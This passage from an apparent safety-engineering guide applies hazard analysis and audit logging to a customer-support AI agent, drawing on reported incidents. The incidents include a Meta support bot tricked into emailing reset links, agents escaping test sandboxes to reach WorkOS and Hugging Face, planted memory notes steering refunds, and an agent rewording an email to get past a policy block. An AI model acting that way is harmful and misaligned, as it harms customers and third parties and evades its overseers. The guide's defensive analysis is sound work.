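The closest case to the booking agent is an AI-assisted support tool that Meta used to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system didn't properly check that the email address matched the one on the account, so strangers received reset links for other people's accounts. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

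The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach affected 20,225 people in total, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound because some account owners may have logged in legitimately, and the total is probably an upper bound for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that the affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora. Attackers reportedly sold some high-profile accounts.

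Meta states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, says the attackers tricked the chatbot simply by asking it. In the hazard analysis, both explanations lead to the same unsafe action: the system sends a reset link to an address that isn't the account owner's. Software outside the model has to check who owns the address, and Meta says this check will be in place before it relaunches the tool.

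The case exposes a weakness in one of the booking firm's controls, the login link. The link would stop strangers from looking up customers' records only if it always went to the address on file. If the agent could fill in the address, as it can with `send_email`, a stranger could ask for a customer's link and read her bookings. The analyst should broaden H1 to include sending anything that gives access to data, such as a password or a link, to someone who isn't entitled to that data.

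Forty-four days passed between the start of the attacks and their discovery, while the analyst had assumed that the finance team would notice wrong refunds after three days. At 40 refunds of €180 a day, 44 days would cost the firm €316,800 instead of €21,600, and the action's reach would rise from level 3 to level 4. Even with the limit of €1,000 a day, the firm would lose €39,600 over 44 days. A finance team would probably notice the firm losing €7,200 a day sooner than Meta noticed stolen accounts, but the analyst should ask the team what would alert it before she keeps the three-day figure.

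### Harm to people outside the firm

WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, found in October 2026 that somebody had copied records from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher then came forward. The researcher had been testing an AI agent on cybersecurity tasks when it left its isolated environment and reached WorkOS. The company and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher says the agent escaped by accident, but neither side has explained publicly how it got out.

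The records included names, phone numbers, and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. The researcher reported deleting the records and sharing none of them. This is a better outcome than the booking firm could expect from a thief, but WorkOS has to rely on the researcher's word.

WorkOS had security weaknesses, including a tool that anyone on the internet could reach and no rate limit on requests. For WorkOS, this was an ordinary data breach except that the intruder was an AI agent. An analyst studying that agent would also need to note that the victim had no part in the test. A similar incident had occurred in July, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped a test environment and targeted the AI company Hugging Face, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

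The booking agent has no browser and can't run code, so it is unlikely to do anything like this, but the two events are a reason to reconsider whom the loss list covers. The analyst found L1 to L3 by asking what the firm and its customers value, and she left out the hotels. If the agent raises a booking from one guest to 500, a hotel may turn away other guests and lose money even if the booking firm pays nothing. She can add a fourth loss, **L4: harm to hotels and other outsiders**, and link it to H3. L4 would also cover strangers who receive phishing messages from the agent. None of H1 to H4 fully describes such messages, so she needs a new hazard, **H5: harmful or deceptive messages sent in the firm's name**.

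### Losses that rarely become public

The six events and the further deletions mostly involve destroyed data, disclosed data or stolen access. Disclosure can also happen without an outside attacker. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a report that in March an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user data to people without authorisation.

None of these cases involves an agent that paid invalid refunds (H2) or left valid requests unanswered (H4). None shows a planted memory causing a loss weeks later, although such attacks have worked in experiments.

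These gaps exist partly because people notice and report some losses more than others. A deleted database stops a business within minutes. A company that exposes personal data may have to notify the authorities, which is why Meta's letter is public. Nobody has to announce a wrong refund of €190, and a customer whose email went unanswered may blame a slow support team.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose companies' agents issue 1,000 wrong refunds and delete 20 databases. The companies notice one in ten of the wrong refunds and publicise one in 100 of those, which produces one public report. They notice every deletion and publicise half, which produces ten. Deletions would then look ten times as common as wrong refunds, although wrong refunds were actually 50 times as common.

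Reporting of agent incidents may improve. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the industry lacks a standard reporting system, but more than 120 organisations have proposed a shared one.

Collections of agent misbehaviour incidents have a similar bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence. But an agent that succeeded would be less likely to be listed, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

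Past incidents are also a poor guide to what attackers will do next. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way. A technique with few known victims now could have many within a year.

### Using incidents in the analysis

For each incident, the analyst asks four questions:

1. **Whose agent was it?** Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. If an attacker was using the agent as a tool, the case belongs in the firm's general security review, because it doesn't show how the booking agent could fail.
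2. **Did anyone suffer harm?** She marks the case as realised, demonstrated or unclear, and notes who made the claim.
3. **Could one of the firm's tools take the same action?** She compares actions and permissions, since a coding agent that deletes a database and a support agent that deletes bookings can cause the same loss.
4. **Does the case contradict anything in the analysis?** It may add a loss, as WorkOS did, or undermine an assumption, as the deleted backups did.

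An analyst can add a row to the analysis or raise a rating because of an incident, but she shouldn't remove a row or lower a rating for reach or reversibility because of a lack of incidents. An action's reach and reversibility don't depend on whether it has happened before. If she finds no incidents, she can write "no public case found", with the date and the sources she searched, so that a colleague doesn't mistake an old search for a current one.

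The firm's own records are better evidence about mistakes, because the firm knows how many requests the agent has handled. If staff have checked 3,000 requests and found no wrong refund, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. An agent handling 100 requests a day could still issue a wrong refund every ten days. The estimate assumes that the checks would have caught every mistake and that future requests will resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who haven't tried yet.

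## Untraceable actions, incident analysis and closing hazards

Public accounts of incidents seldom describe how the safeguards performed, so the booking firm has to learn this from its own records. OWASP's threat guide covers agents whose actions nobody can trace or account for under T8, Repudiation and Untraceability. In its copilot example, an attacker takes over an assistant by email, and without logs the company cannot detect the takeover or investigate it later.

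In that example, the email starts the problem and the missing log makes it worse. A missing log removes the evidence that a control worked, and it also means people take longer to stop an unsafe action. When the planted note led to 40 refunds a day of €180 each, the finance team noticed after three days. If the firm had no record of which notes the agent relied on, it might need four more days to find the false one. The total would then rise from €21,600 to €50,400, and the action's reach from level 3 to level 4. The firm could stop all refunds while it searched, but valid claims would then go unpaid (H4).

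OWASP's scoring system, AIVSS, rates an example of missing logs at 8.3 (High). The base score is only 5.3 because the fault leaks no data and the system keeps running. Neither score measures what the logging gap would cost the booking firm. It is more useful to increase the "days until someone stops it" figure for each action the gap affects.

### When a missing record is a hazard in itself

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Vehicle software already has to be traceable from end to end, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), but agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks face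 no equivalent requirement.

An agent that handles holiday bookings is probably not high-risk under the Act. A firm that does have a legal duty to keep records should add a loss, such as a fine or a lost licence, and the hazard "the system acts without the record that the law requires". A correct refund would then count as unsafe if the agent paid it while logging was off.

A missing record can also be a hazard when no law requires the record. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to draft hazard analyses. One hazard it identifies is a model call that the tool never logs. People rely on the tool's output as evidence of safety, so they need to be able to trace each safety rule back to the prompt that produced it.

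### A disputed refund

Suppose a customer phones in June to ask why her trip has disappeared. The firm finds that the agent cancelled the trip and refunded €380 in May. She says she asked for neither and never received the money.

The firm needs eight items to reconstruct the refund. Most appear in the lists of audit fields in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

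| Item | What the record shows | What the firm can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting person | The email came from an address that isn't on file, and nobody logged in | Whether the firm had any reason to think the customer had written |
| Credential used | The agent's own token, used from the agent's server | Whether the agent or a member of staff paid the refund |
| Content in context | The email gave a new bank account | Where the account number came from |
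| Memory read | A note told the agent to accept new bank details by email | Why the agent didn't question the change |
| Model and tool versions | The supplier has replaced the model since May | Whether a test today uses the same system |
| Arguments | €380 to an account ending in 41 | Where the agent sent the money |
| Result | The payment service confirmed the transfer | Whether the money left the firm |
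| Approval | The manager approved €380, but her screen didn't show the account | Whether she saw the request, and what she agreed to |

With all eight items, the firm can see that it accepted a cancellation and a new account without checking who had written. It can then delete the note, add the account to the manager's screen and look for other refunds that relied on the same note. The items don't prove that the customer is honest, since she could have used a second email address.

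If the memory record were missing, the firm would probably blame the email and leave the note in place. If the approval record gave only a name and a time, the manager might take the blame for an account she never saw. The action's arguments, such as the recipient, are easy to overlook. Zhao points out that a September 2026 draft standard for agent identity includes the requested action among its minimum audit fields, but not its arguments.

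To delete the note safely, the firm also needs to know which later notes the agent based on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 153 of 435 works dealt with where stored content came from. Most of the 153 used static logs, which don't record how one note led to another.

The record should include failed attempts too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the text of an email after a policy check blocks it, and gets approval on the second try. A log with only the final email would not show that the agent had worked around a refusal. The booking firm would have the same problem if the manager rejected a refund of €380 and the log showed only two later refunds of €190.

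Nian and colleagues also prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if the log omits the time of each cancellation, an analyst can't tell from it whether the agent paid before or after cancelling. Speed is a poor reason to leave fields out, because in their test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in a support inbox.

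### Linking the records

The eight items come from several systems, including the mail server, the agent's software and the payment service. The firm needs a shared identifier to link them, or an investigator may fill the gaps with guesses.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 64 cases from a simulated banking agent. Before each action, the agent had to list the inputs it relied on, using short labels such as "in-3". In 28 cases, a reader needed a table linking labels to records to tell which record the agent meant. Without the table, the right answer was that the evidence didn't identify the record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named one anyway in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of its guesses happened to be correct. With the table, it gave 24 answers that the evidence supported.

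A simple program that looked up the labels made no mistakes with or without the table. The booking firm should therefore keep the links between its records and look them up with ordinary software. A language model's explanation of the disputed refund might well be right, but the firm couldn't use it to settle the dispute.

### Why agent actions are hard to trace

Logs of function calls often lack detail, according to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026). Developers don't foresee which calls will matter in an attack, or they turn off full logging because it slows the system down or raises privacy concerns.

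Even a detailed log may not show who took an action. If the booking agent shares a database account with the finance team's reporting program, the log can't show which of them looked up a customer. If an agent works under a person's account, its actions can be mistaken for that person's. In one of OWASP's copilot examples, an attacker makes the assistant corrupt customer records, and the changes appear to be the user's own. At the booking firm, an employee might ask the agent to move 40 guests out of a flooded hotel. The log should name both the employee and the agent, so that the employee isn't blamed if the agent moves the wrong guests.

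When several agents work at once, each leaves only a partial log. With the refund checker in place, one refund would leave entries in both agents' logs and in the payment service's. The *Singapore Consensus* assigns responsibility for keeping these records consistent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. How an investigator reads the logs also matters. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested language models on logs of failed tasks. They were better at identifying the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, but found the exact mistake more reliably when they read it step by step.

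The firm can't settle the matter by running the agent again, because a model can respond differently to the same email. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that investigators can often follow the chain from a user's request to a tool call. But even a complete record of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation for what the agent did.

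The agent's own explanation may not help either. It might have written "customer confirmed new account" beside the refund when the planted note was the real cause. Yun and colleagues stress that citing a source doesn't prove that the source influenced the agent.

A better check is to run the disputed email on a test copy 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, using the model version from May. If the agent accepts the new account 60 times with the note and five times without it, the note clearly matters. The test won't always be conclusive. In one case, Yun and colleagues did two runs with the suspect input and two without it, and the incident didn't recur in any of them.

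### What a signed log can't show

OWASP recommends cryptographic logging that nobody can alter. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so it doesn't show that they were true or that none is missing.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed this with aider, a coding agent. They made its software leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

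Records can also be incomplete when nobody interferes with them. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research agent. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records lacked tool calls that the model had made. The software had rejected replies that contained several calls or an invalid argument, and had recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

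Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original copies to different readers. The best AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

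A second log, which the researchers kept outside the agent's software, worked far better. In one set of runs, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs were all coding tasks in a test environment, but the method suits the booking firm because its payment service, database and mail server already keep their own logs. A program can compare these with the agent's log every night to find records missing from either side. A payment missing from the agent's log could mean a lost entry or a stolen token, while an entry with no matching payment could mean a failed refund or a false record.

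The outside logs show what the agent did to bookings and money, but not which emails and notes the model read first. To check that, the firm would need a separate program that records the messages between the agent and the model.

### Personal data in the log

A full log contains everything the agent has read. If the firm stored every result from `query_customers`, the log would become a second customer database, and its theft would cause the same loss (L2) as emailing the records to a stranger.

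Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores only hashes of prompts and responses by default. The firm can use a hash to confirm that a saved email is the one the agent read, but it can't recover the text of a deleted email from its hash. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the content of each entry. When a person asks for their data to be erased, the gateway removes the content and leaves the entry and the hash chain intact. The firm could still show that it had paid a refund, but not what the email said.

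The firm has to compromise on how long it keeps the text. In the planted refund case, the stranger wrote in March and the agent paid in May, so with a 30-day limit the firm would have deleted the email before anybody looked for it. The firm could keep encrypted emails for a year, restrict who can read them, and log customer numbers instead of copies of customer records.

### A test for closing a hazard

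The analyst can now decide which entries in the hazard log to close. Each entry needs five things:

1. a named unsafe action
2. a control that prevents it or limits the harm
3. a test result, with the date and versions
4. a trace that would show if the control failed
5. a condition for reopening the entry

"Prompt injection: fixed" fails on the first point, because it names a threat instead of an action.

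Zhao's method for checking claims about agents helps with the fourth. In a constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to the checkable claim that, in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm had prior approval for that recipient and that attachment. There are three possible verdicts. If the approval log is complete, one email without approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the firm has to match every email in the mail server's log to an approval. If part of the approval log is missing, the claim may be undecidable, and it would be a mistake to call the gap a violation.

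The analyst should treat "undecidable" as open. The table applies the test to two entries.

| | Passes | Stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The agent retrieves another customer's bookings for a logged-in customer (H1) | The agent pays a refund to an account that isn't the customer's (H2) |
| Control | `query_customers` returns only the logged-in customer's bookings | The manager approves refunds above €200 |
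| Test result | 500 attempts to get other customers' bookings all failed | The manager rejected seven of ten invalid requests |
| Trace | The database logs who was logged in and whose bookings it returned, and a program compares the two every night | The approval log gives the amount but not the account |
| Reopen if | The names differ, the comparison doesn't run, or the firm changes the tool, the login link or the database permissions | The entry is still open |

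The 500 failed attempts are strong evidence because ordinary software applies the same check every time. If the control were the model's resistance to hidden instructions, the same result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, and an attacker could keep trying. The analyst should also test the trace by putting a mismatch into a copy of the database log and seeing whether the program reports it, because a month without alarms might only mean that the program doesn't work.

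The second entry would stay open even if the manager rejected all ten requests, because she never sees refunds of €200 or less and the log can't show which account she approved. A better control would have the payment service send refunds only to the card used to pay for the booking. Its own log would then show both cards. Some customers will have closed that card, so a member of staff has to verify them and pay another way, or their valid claims will go unpaid (H4).

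H1 stays open after the analyst closes the first entry, because the agent could still send the right customer's itinerary to the wrong address, and a poisoned email tool could copy it to an outsider. The analyst closes a hazard only when every unsafe action listed under it has passed.

OWASP recommends reassessing an agent when its tools, models or memory change, when new attacks appear, and at scheduled reviews. Because each entry names its control, the analyst can reopen only the entries whose controls are affected by a change. When the supplier replaces the language model, she has to reopen every entry that relies on the model to resist hidden instructions. The entry that relies on the limit on `query_customers` can stay closed, because the limit works the same way whichever model makes the call.
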